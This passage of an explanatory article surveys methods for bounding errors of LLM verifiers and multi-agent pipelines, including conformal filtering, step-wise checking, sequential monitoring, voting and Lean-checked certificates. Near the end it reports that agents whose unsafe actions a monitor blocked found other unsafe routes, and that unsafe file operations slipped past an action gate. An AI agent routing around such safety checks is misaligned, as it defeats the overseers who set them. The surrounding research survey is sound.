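If a new wrong proof comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to last among the 100. It must rank in the top ten to pass, so its chance of passing is 10%.

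This method is called split conformal prediction. With n examples and a permitted error rate of α, the threshold is the kth smallest score, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

In the example, k = 100 × 0.9 = 90. If k is larger than n, there are too few examples to set a threshold, and the checker must reject everything. Setting a threshold that limits false acceptances to one in 940, the rate needed in the earlier base-rate example, would therefore take at least 939 wrong proofs.

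The calculation makes no assumption about how the model produces its scores. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) states that the main condition is exchangeability, meaning that reordering the old cases and the new one would not change their joint probability. Even random scores would satisfy the 10% limit, but the checker would then accept only about 10% of correct proofs. Better scores raise that share without weakening the limit.

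### Dropping doubtful claims

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) applies this method to answers that mix true and false claims. GPT-4 writes an answer and splits it into claims. To estimate how certain each claim is, the system has GPT-4 write five more answers to the same question and counts how many of them also contain the claim. It then deletes every claim whose count is below a threshold and merges the rest back into prose.

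To set the threshold, people label the claims in a sample of answers, and the researchers find the lowest safe threshold for each answer. Suppose an answer has claims with scores of 5, 4, 2 and 1, and only the one that scored 2 is false. A safe threshold must be above 2, so the system also loses the true claim that scored 1. The kth smallest of these safe thresholds becomes the threshold for new answers. Mohri and Hashimoto prove that

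1 − α ≤ Pr[all remaining claims are correct] ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

The upper limit means that the filter is barely stricter than it needs to be. The limit holds only if deleting claims never makes a correct answer incorrect.

The test used 50 hand-labelled answers from each of three sets of questions. On biographies, about 25% to 30% of GPT-4's original answers were free of errors, and deleting around half the claims raised this share to about 80%. On mathematics problems, deleting roughly a tenth of the claims raised the share from about 75% to 90%.

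An empty answer counts as correct under this guarantee. If a system returned nothing for 50 of 100 questions and made errors on 10 of the others, it would meet a 90% target even though 20% of its non-empty answers contained errors. Mohri and Hashimoto report that their system usually shortened the biographies and rarely emptied them, but the theorem does not ensure this.

### Keeping the steps that a claim rests on

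Deleting claims one by one works better for biographies than for proofs, where claims often depend on earlier ones. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) uses the example of the standard proof that √2 is irrational, in which "p² is even" follows from "p² = 2q²". If the filter deletes the equation, the claim that p² is even loses its support.

Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, require every claim kept in an answer to follow from the question, accepted background knowledge and the claims kept before it. GPT-4o draws a graph that links each claim to the earlier ones it rests on. The system keeps only claims whose estimated risk is below a threshold, then deletes any that rest on a claim already removed. For each answer in the calibration sample, the researchers find the risk level at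 which this procedure first keeps a wrong or unsupported claim. They use those levels to set the threshold for new answers.

The steps that remain form a correct and coherent argument with probability at least 1 − α. This holds even if GPT-4o draws bad graphs, because a missing link leaves unsupported claims in the calibration answers, which makes the threshold stricter. But it requires people to judge the filtered arguments directly. To save work, Rubin-Toles and colleagues set thresholds using labels for individual claims, a method that relies on the graphs being right. On mathematics problems, these thresholds still met their targets when people judged the filtered arguments directly. On a second set of problems, which had only labels for individual claims, the results sometimes missed the target range.

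On the mathematics problems, the system reached 90% correctness while keeping close to 80% of the claims. Only 64% of the error-free outputs contained the right final answer, the same share as with the earlier method.

Rubin-Toles and colleagues also asked the model to complete the filtered solutions. At the strictest setting they report, with α = 5%, this cut the error rate from 28% to 10%. When the earlier method did the filtering, the error rate fell only to 26%. The guarantee does not cover the completed solutions, because the model adds new steps after the filtering.

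People may also disagree about whether a claim "follows", since a step that is obvious to a mathematician may need explaining to a pupil. GPT-4o also had trouble drawing graphs for long arguments. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) extends the approach to scientific text in which a model corrects its own earlier statements.

### Scoring each step with ARES

A checker that reads a whole argument at once can approve a step because it follows from an earlier mistake. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduces ARES to avoid this. ARES judges each step using only the given facts and the earlier steps it has provisionally accepted.

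ARES uses an entailment model, usually a language model, to estimate the probability that a set of premises implies a claim. It scores the first step against the given facts, then keeps that step as a premise with probability equal to its score. It scores the second step against the premises it has kept, and continues this way through the last step. ARES repeats this many times and averages the scores for each step.

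Suppose the first step scores 0.8, and the second scores 0.9 if ARES has kept the first and 0.1 if it has not. The second step's average score is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If the first step had scored 0, the second would have scored only 0.1, even though it follows well from the first.

For an argument with m derived steps, You and colleagues prove that all the averages are within ε of their exact values with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of runs is at least

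ln(2m/δ) / (2ε²).

With ten steps, 265 runs are enough to estimate ARES's scores with an error of at most 0.1 and 90% confidence. This error is measured against the average that the same entailment model would give over infinitely many runs. If the model mistakes an invalid step for a valid one, more runs only make the wrong score more precise. The theorem therefore limits sampling error but not how often ARES accepts a bad step. It also doesn't account for errors in the given facts.

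ARES worked best on artificial chains of rules from which the researchers had removed one rule, so that every later step rested on a mistake. Using GPT-4o-mini, it had an F1 score of 90.3%, compared with 62.8% when the same model judged whole chains. F1 combines the share of errors a method finds with the share of its alarms that are right, averaged here over sound and unsound steps. On PRMBench, a set of more natural mathematical arguments, ARES scored 64.0% and the whole-chain judge 64.3%. You et al. point out that natural data sets contain fewer propagated errors, and that the annotators did not always mark them.

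### Monitoring an agent as it works

Developers often want to stop an agent's run early if it is going to fail. But if they check a verifier's score after every step, each check is another chance to stop a good run by mistake, so a threshold suited to a single check stops too many good runs.

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, address this with a sequential test, which remains valid however many times someone looks at the results. After each step t, their method estimates

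Mₜ = Pr[scores so far | the run fails] / Pr[scores so far | the run succeeds].

It stops the run if this ratio exceeds a threshold. If the probabilities were known exactly, the ratio would be a martingale across successful runs, and its average would stay at 1. At most 10% of successful runs could then ever reach a ratio of 10, so a threshold of 10 would limit false alarms to 10% of these runs.

In practice, E-valuator has to learn the ratio from past runs. It therefore records the highest ratio reached by each successful run in a separate sample, and sets the threshold from those values. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of sample, it will stop at most a share α of future successful runs. For α = 10% and δ = 5%, the sample must contain at least 29 successful runs before E-valuator can stop any run. Sadhuka and colleagues found that a few hundred runs gave good results.

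This guarantee limits false alarms, which protects completeness, but it does not limit how many failing runs E-valuator misses. On one set of questions, with a false alarm limit of 40%, E-valuator flagged 78% of failing runs and 31% of successful ones. A raw threshold on the verifier's score flagged 84% of failing runs but also 60% of successful ones. Sadhuka and colleagues note that users can swap the roles of successful and failing runs to limit missed failures instead. A developer would need that version for a soundness guarantee.

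*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes a method that limits the chance of accepting a false claim to a chosen level δ. For each check, q is an upper bound on the chance that a false claim passes. Every passed check multiplies the evidence by 1/q, and one failed check leads to rejection. The verifier accepts the claim when the evidence reaches 1/δ. If q is ½ and δ is 1%, seven passed checks are enough, since 2⁷ = 128 exceeds 100. A false claim then has at most a 1% chance of acceptance, however the model adapts its answers. Justifying q for every check is difficult, and q must include the chance that the person carrying out the check makes a mistake.

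### How many examples does a learned verifier need?

Developers can also train a verifier on labelled arguments. The number of arguments they need depends on what the verifier is meant to do. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) analyses several possible goals.

Their weakest goal is a "simple" verifier, which makes mistakes on at most a share ε of new arguments from the same source as the training examples. Suppose the learner chooses from H candidate verifiers, one of which is perfect. It can pick any candidate that agrees with all the labels, and with probability at least 1 − δ it will meet the goal if the number of examples is at least

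(ln H + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

For a million candidates, ε = 1% and δ = 5%, this is about 1,700 examples. A candidate that is wrong at least 1% of the time has at most a 0.99¹⁷⁰⁰ chance, or about one in 26 million, of matching every label. Even with a million such candidates, the chance that any of them matches every label is below 5%.

A simple verifier is risky when a generator can use its feedback. If the verifier rejects step six, the generator can replace that step and try again until the argument passes. The new arguments no longer come from the source that supplied the training examples, so the 1% limit does not apply to them.

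Balcan and colleagues therefore define "trustable" verifiers, which for most problems must reject every wrong argument, including arguments unlike any in the training data. The table shows how many examples are enough for a million candidates, with δ = 5%.

| Goal | Training data | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Simple: judge 99% of new arguments correctly | Arguments with the first wrong step marked | About 1,700 |
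| Trustable, few correct proofs per problem: on 99% of problems, accept all of them and nothing else | Problems with all their correct proofs | About 1,700 |
| Trustable, many correct proofs per problem: never accept a wrong one, and on 99% of problems accept at least 90% of the correct ones | Problems with one random correct proof each | About 690 million |

For the last goal, the learner keeps every candidate that agrees with the data and accepts a proof only if they all do. The perfect verifier is always among them, so the learner never accepts a wrong proof, even after a single example. Further examples let it accept more of the correct proofs. Balcan and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that accepts at least half of the correct proofs needs a number of examples proportional to the number of candidates.

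Structure among the candidates can greatly reduce the number of examples needed. Suppose there are 20 possible rules of inference, and each candidate allows a different subset of them. There are about a million candidates, but the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of rules, because every correct proof shows that the rules it uses are allowed.

All three results in the table assume that one candidate is perfect. This is plausible when the candidates are sets of explicit rules, but hard to establish for a neural network that judges ordinary prose.

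### An average over cases

*Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) distinguishes the average guarantee that conformal prediction provides from a stronger, conditional guarantee that would hold for each kind of input. Suppose 80% of the questions a system receives are easy, and 98.75% of its filtered answers to these are correct. If only 55% of its filtered answers to the hard questions are correct, the overall rate is still 90%. The system therefore meets a 90% guarantee, even though someone who asks a hard question has a 45% chance of getting a wrong answer.

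The guaranteed rate is also an average over possible calibration samples, but a developer has only one sample, which may be unusually easy. A theorem in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) implies that, with 99 examples and a 90% target, the long-run rate typically varies by about 3 percentage points from sample to sample and can fall below 85% for about 6% of samples. When Mohri and Hashimoto set thresholds from 25 answers and tested them on another 25, the measured rates had a standard deviation of about 9 points, partly because the test sets were small. Larger calibration samples reduce this variation, and the kind of guarantee that Sadhuka and colleagues use separately limits the chance of an unlucky sample.

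More examples of the old questions don't help if the questions change. In the example above, if hard questions rose from 20% to 60% of the total, the share of correct answers would fall from 90% to 72.5%, even though the model and the threshold stayed the same. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) lists other changes that can break the exchangeability assumption, including different wording, a new model writing the answers and deliberately misleading input. A developer who upgrades the model therefore needs to label a new sample.

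Training a generator to earn high scores also changes the cases being scored. Mohri and Hashimoto's score measures how often a model repeats a claim. As the self-play experiments showed, training on majority votes can make a model repeat the same wrong answer almost every time. Its false claims would then receive top scores, and a threshold set before training would keep them.

### Trying again until something passes

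Repeated attempts can also make accepted answers less reliable, even if neither the generator nor the verifier changes. Suppose a model attempts 80 easy problems and 20 hard ones, with a 90% chance of solving each easy problem on any attempt and a 1% chance for each hard one. The verifier accepts every correct solution and 5% of wrong ones, and the model retries each problem until a solution passes.

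| Attempts allowed per problem | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Share of accepted solutions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.2 | 1.4 | 1.9% |
| 10 | 81.1 | 8.1 | 9.1% |
| No limit | 82.9 | 17.1 | 17.1% |

For any single problem, the chance that an accepted solution is wrong does not depend on the number of attempts. *Odds Law* (2026) explains that acceptance multiplies the odds of correctness by the ratio of the verifier's true and false acceptance rates, which here is 20. This raises the odds from 9 to 180 on an easy problem, but only from 1/99 to about 1/5 on a hard one. Extra attempts change which problems produce accepted solutions. Easy problems produce one almost immediately, so most later acceptances come from hard problems, where an accepted solution is about five times as likely to be wrong as correct. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) describes a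 similar shift when developers use accepted solutions as training data.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied repeated attempts at programming tasks. They accepted a program if it passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, then checked whether it was correct with a much larger set of tests. The share of accepted programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts. It was also higher for weaker models, some of which could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries.

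Stroebl and colleagues also considered the harm of accepting a wrong program. When this harm was four times the benefit of accepting a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they examined. In the example above, the best limit would be two. The models in the study are old, but the ceiling applies to any generator whose verifier sometimes accepts wrong solutions.

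Running the verifier several times on the same solution can help or hurt, depending on how the developer combines the verdicts. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) considers a wrong answer with a one in four chance of passing each independent check. With three checks, its chance of acceptance rises to 58% if one pass is enough, but falls to 16% if two are required. Majority voting makes a wrong answer more likely to be accepted if it passes a single check more than half the time. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) shows that extra checks increase false acceptances if most wrong answers are of this kind.

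If a system retries, a developer can still obtain a valid statistical limit by treating the whole loop as one case. The developer runs the loop on a sample of problems, has experts label only the solutions it finally returns, and sets the threshold from those results. The limit holds only while the generator, the verifier, the kind of problem and the permitted number of attempts stay the same.

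## Can a whole pipeline of agents be given a guarantee?

A developer can treat a whole loop as one case and limit how often it returns a wrong answer, but the limit doesn't show which agent made the mistake or how to prevent it. Many proposals therefore try to combine guarantees about the separate agents into an overall guarantee. This works only if the developer knows how the agents' errors combine, or can stop an error before the next agent uses it.

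### How errors accumulate

Suppose a task has 100 steps, each correct 99% of the time, and a single wrong step ruins the result. If the steps fail independently, all 100 succeed with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

Without independence, a task whose 100 steps each succeed 99% of the time could itself succeed anywhere from 0% to 99% of the time. It succeeds 99% of the time if all the steps fail on the same occasions, and never if no two steps fail on the same occasion, because their 1% failure rates then add up to 100%. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) makes the general point that no formula based only on the separate probabilities can give the probability that everything is right.

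By the union bound, the chance that at least one step fails is at most the sum of the steps' failure rates, because the sum counts overlapping failures more than once. To keep this sum below 1% over 100 steps, a developer needs an error rate below 0.01% per step, or one in 10,000. Showing by testing alone that one step meets this standard, with 95% confidence, would take about 30,000 trials without an error.

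### Voting at each step

A system can lower the error rate of a step by asking a model repeatedly until one answer leads by k votes. Suppose there are two possible answers, and each vote independently has probability p of being right. The right answer then wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

This is because every sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead has a mirror image, with the right and wrong votes swapped, that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The original is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as its mirror image, so this ratio is also the odds that the right answer wins.

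With p = 0.9 and k = 6, the odds that a step succeeds are 9⁶, or 531,441 to 1. A thousand steps then all succeed 99.8% of the time, with about 7.5 votes per step. Without voting, they would almost never all succeed. The votes within each step must be independent, but the union bound gives the same 99.8% even if the steps depend on each other.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tested this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. Their system, MAKER, called a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 mini, repeatedly for each move. Each call received only the current position, the previous move and a rule for choosing the next one. MAKER discarded answers that were too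 long or badly formatted, and accepted a move once it led by three votes.

MAKER completed the puzzle without an error, which fits the formula. If the model makes about one error in 1,000 answers, a lead of three should give a perfect run 99.9% of the time, and a lead of two only about 35% of the time.

Step 10,241 needed 18 votes. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, but in some answers the model read one list from the wrong end and moved disk 13 onto a peg whose top disk was disk 2. Two of these answers gave the same illegal move but different resulting positions, so MAKER counted them as different answers. This split the wrong votes and made it easier for the right answer to pull ahead.

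How the wrong votes split can greatly affect whether the right answer wins. Li and Li (2026), in *From Discovery to Decision*, consider 16 votes, each with a 30% chance of being right and a 10% chance of being blank. The right answer wins 7.4% of the time if all the wrong votes go to one answer, and 88.7% of the time if they spread evenly over 32 answers.

When a model is usually wrong on a step, voting makes the result worse. With p = 0.4 and two possible answers, a single vote is right 40% of the time, but requiring a lead of three reduces this to 23%, and a lead of six to 8%. One such step among the thousand in the earlier example would cut the chance of a perfect run from 99.8% to about 8%. Meyerson and colleagues estimated error rates on 10,000 randomly chosen steps, fewer than 1% of the total, so their sample would probably miss a single bad step.

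More votes do not solve this problem. Li and Li examined a 70-billion-parameter model's answers to a set of mathematics problems. Increasing the number of attempts from 16 to 1,024 raised the share of problems with at least one right answer from 80.0% to 95.2%, but the most common answer was still right only about 60% of the time. Correlated errors also create a minimum error rate that adding voters cannot reduce. For agents that are right 80% of the time, *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) puts this minimum at between 21% and 90% of a single agent's error rate.

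Changing the input between votes can help, because the model is less likely to repeat a mistake. In a word-sorting task, Li and Li rearranged the input for each call. Accuracy barely changed for single answers but rose by 21.1 percentage points for the vote.

MAKER's result is about executing a known method. The prompt supplied the strategy, and a short conventional program could have checked every move. In a proof or a legal analysis, someone also has to find the right steps. Meyerson and colleagues leave this mostly to future work, although they report promising early results on multiplication when models also divided up the task.

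### Contracts between agents

A contract specifies what an agent may assume about its input and what its output must satisfy. Suppose one agent lists a customer's payments, and the next reads the last entry to find the most recent payment. The second agent will be right only if the list is complete and in date order. The contract therefore requires both, and a program checks the list against the payment records before the second agent starts.

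If each agent's output condition implies the next agent's input condition, and software checks every condition exactly, then the final condition holds for every result that passes all the checks. This guarantee does not weaken as the pipeline gets longer, because the process stops whenever a condition is violated. However many checks there are, they do not catch errors that violate none of the conditions.

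The pipeline also has to stop when a check fails. *A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design* (Leoveanu-Condrei, 2025) proposes software that adds contracts to every call to a language model. If an output breaks its contract, the software sends the model the error messages and asks for a correction. If the corrections fail too, a developer can let the program continue with the original output, but then the next agent can no longer rely on the contract.

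An accurate verifier can also receive the wrong material. Yin describes a verifier that judged all 42 of its test cases correctly. When it was used, the model under test divided a problem into the wrong parts, so the verifier correctly checked parts that did not make up the original problem. In another failure, the model changed the answer while combining the parts, and the verifier never received the final version. A contract therefore has to cover how the pipeline splits a task and combines the results, as well as the work on each part.

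Checks that cover several claims at once can help locate an error. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) gives the example of a four-step proof that the sum of two even numbers is even. The third step contains the error 2k + 2j = 2(k + j + 1). Suppose the agent responsible for that step gives no verdict, but a joint check of the first three steps fails. If other agents have already confirmed the first two, the error must be in the third. If the second step is also unresolved, the failed check does not show which of the two is wrong.

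Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik prove how many claims such a network will leave unresolved when agents abstain, checks time out or messages get lost. They assume that every verdict that arrives is correct, so their theorems concern completeness and do not cover an agent that confidently approves a false step.

### Certificates, scores and stopping times

Koomullil's May 2026 proposal attaches certificates to a pipeline's results, and Lean checks the certificates. Koomullil distinguishes computational verification, which shows that an output meets a stated specification given the pipeline's inputs, from semantic verification, which would show that a diagnosis or legal brief is correct. The certificates provide only computational verification. For example, a certificate can prove that a program correctly calculated the share of claims labelled "supported", but not that the language model that applied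 the labels understood the evidence.

The code declares such dependencies as axioms, so anyone can list them with Lean's `#print axioms` command. Koomullil identifies five assumptions about models or people that mathematics cannot remove: paraphrases keep the original meaning, the model correctly judges whether evidence supports a claim, splitting an answer into claims preserves its content, confidence scores for reasoning steps are reliable, and repeated samples are independent. An auditor can use the list to see what needs testing, but the assumptions may still be false.

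Koomullil also has a theorem about the stability of whole pipelines. Suppose the first stage at most doubles any change in its input and its certificate covers changes up to 0.5, while the second stage's decision stays the same for changes smaller than 0.3. Then any change to the original input smaller than 0.15 leaves the final decision unchanged. Lean has checked this result for two stages. Koomullil gave a written proof for longer pipelines but had not yet completed it in Lean.

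A stable answer can still be false. For example, a pipeline that approves every loan application is perfectly stable, because changing an application never changes the decision.

Other proposals give each conclusion a reliability score. *Structured Abductive-Deductive-Inductive Reasoning for LLMs via Algebraic Invariants* (Gilda and Gilda, 2026) proposes a weakest-link rule, under which a conclusion's score may not exceed that of its least reliable premise. A conclusion drawn from premises with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 could score at most 0.3, whereas averaging would give it 0.7 and hide the weak premise.

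The rule sets an upper limit, and the conclusion may deserve a lower score. Gilda and Gilda's usual method takes the minimum, so ten premises with scores of 0.95 give a conclusion of 0.95. If the premises are independent and each is 95% likely, as in the earlier example, the conclusion's score should be about 0.6. The scores are also partly a matter of choice. For instance, Gilda and Gilda cap informal evidence at 70% and formal proofs at 99% without measuring how often claims of each kind are true. They tested their software on more than 100,000 generated cases, which is evidence that it follows the scoring rules but not that the scores are accurate.

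A third result bounds how long a pipeline takes. In *The 4/δ Bound*, Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues (2025) model a loop in which a language model must get a program through four stages, from writing the code to satisfying a solver. If each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability at least δ, the expected number of attempts is at most 4/δ. With δ = 0.5, the loop takes at most eight attempts on average.

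The paper reports a close match between the theorem's predictions and more than 90,000 simulated trials. However, the simulation drew its waiting times from the probability distribution the theorem assumes, so the match confirms the arithmetic but not that real models have a constant chance of success from one attempt to the next.

The bound also does not show that the loop's conclusion is true. If the claim is false and a developer has replaced the solver in the last stage with a language model that accepts some wrong proofs, the model will accept one after enough retries, and the loop will end as the theorem predicts. With a sound verifier, the chance of success at that stage would be zero, so the theorem would not apply and the loop would never end.

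### Permitted actions and true conclusions

Many guarantees for agents concern their actions. A program can check that an agent logs in before it reads data, stays within a budget, or never runs a forbidden command. These conditions are much easier to state exactly than "the agent's report is correct" because they refer to events that software can observe. They don't ensure that the report is correct, since an agent can follow every rule about sending reports and still send a false one.

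Koomullil tested a gate of this kind on 18 unsafe file operations the researchers inserted into an agent's work. The gate blocked 12 of them, while a simple list of forbidden patterns blocked five. Five of the six that got through were deletions within a permitted limit of five. The sixth moved a recently changed file, and the rule for moving files had no condition about age. The theorem held because every permitted action satisfied the written rules, but the rules did not forbid everything the researchers considered unsafe.

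*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies of how developers specify, verify and enforce rules for agents. It found no system with formally grounded safety guarantees for whole tasks. Monitoring agents as they work was the most mature method, but its guarantees covered only single actions or short sequences. Writing the rules was also difficult. On one benchmark, language models translated only 24.8% to 34.2% of descriptions into a formal planning language with the right meaning.

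Blocking unsafe actions may not lead to good results either. In one study in the review, agents carried out transactions for customers while a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This finding comes from a single study, and Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues gave seven of the review's nine main claims their lowest certainty rating.

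### A refund pipeline with five agents

The earlier airline refund example shows how these guarantees fit together. Under the airline's policy, a delay of at least five hours earns a refund only if the passenger does not travel. Employees have reviewed the formal version of this policy. Software takes the length of the delay from departure records, and a language model extracts the other facts from the passenger's message.

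| Agent's task | Condition for continuing | What checks it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List the facts in the message | The list matches the message | Statistics: a model scores the match, and a threshold set on labelled cases lets through at most 5% of wrong lists on average |
| 2. Decide whether a refund is due | The decision follows from the formal policy and the listed facts | Solver |
| 3. List the charges to refund | Every refundable charge in the booking records appears exactly once, and the total is right | Proof: a program with a Lean proof checks the list |
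| 4. Write to the passenger | The letter agrees with the decision and the facts | Model: a second language model compares them |
| 5. Request the payment | The approved total goes to the original card, and only once | Proof: a payment gate with a Lean proof enforces the rule |

The proofs for agents 3 and 5 apply to the programs that check their work, so the agents can remain untrusted. The payment gate also compares the requested amount with the total the earlier program approved, so an agent cannot change the figure after the check. If any condition fails, the case goes to an employee. The software records whether the check rejected the result or could not run.

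Suppose a passenger takes a flight that leaves six hours late, then writes, "The delay ruined everything. I never made it to my sister's wedding." The first agent wrongly records that the passenger did not travel. The model that scores the match makes the same mistake, and the list passes as one of the permitted 5%.

From there, every check works as designed. The solver proves that a refund is due, because the delay was at least five hours and the list records the passenger as not having travelled. The third agent lists a fare of €180 and a baggage fee of €30, and the proved program confirms the total of €210. The letter says that the airline is giving a refund because the passenger did not travel. The second language model finds that this agrees with the decision and the facts, and the gate sends €210 to the right card, even though the airline did not owe the refund.

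More solvers or proofs in the later stages would not have helped, because they would all have started from the same false premise. The airline could instead have the first check compare the list with the boarding records. The check would find that the passenger had boarded and stop the case. The guarantee would then depend on the boarding records being right, which is easier to test than a model's reading of a message. A mistake in the formal policy would still go undetected.

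The airline cannot calculate an error rate for the whole pipeline by combining the rows of the table. The guarantee in the first row limits the share of wrong lists that pass, but the share of refunds that are wrong also depends on how often the first agent makes mistakes. The guarantees in the rows with proofs and solvers depend on assumptions with no measured error rate, such as the accuracy of the formal policy. No one has measured how often the second language model approves a bad letter, either.

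An audit of the final results avoids this problem. Suppose auditors randomly choose 299 of the refunds the pipeline paid in October, check each one against the written policy and the original records without relying on the first agent's list, and find no mistakes. If more than 1% of October's refunds had been wrong, the chance of finding none in the sample would have been below 5%. This calculation doesn't assume that the agents' errors are independent or, because it concerns only October, that the future will resemble the past.

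The strongest statement the airline could then truthfully make is:

> "If our checking software and computers worked correctly and our booking records were correct, every refund this system paid in October followed from our formal policy and the facts the system had recorded, and was paid once, in the correct amount, to the original card. Based on an audit of 299 randomly chosen refunds, we are 95% confident that at most 1% of the refunds we paid were not owed."

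The airline could not say that a particular refund was correct unless auditors had checked it. The statement also doesn't cover the letters or the passengers whose requests the system did not approve. To make the same claim about November, the airline would need a new audit, or good reason to believe that the messages, the policy and the models had not changed.
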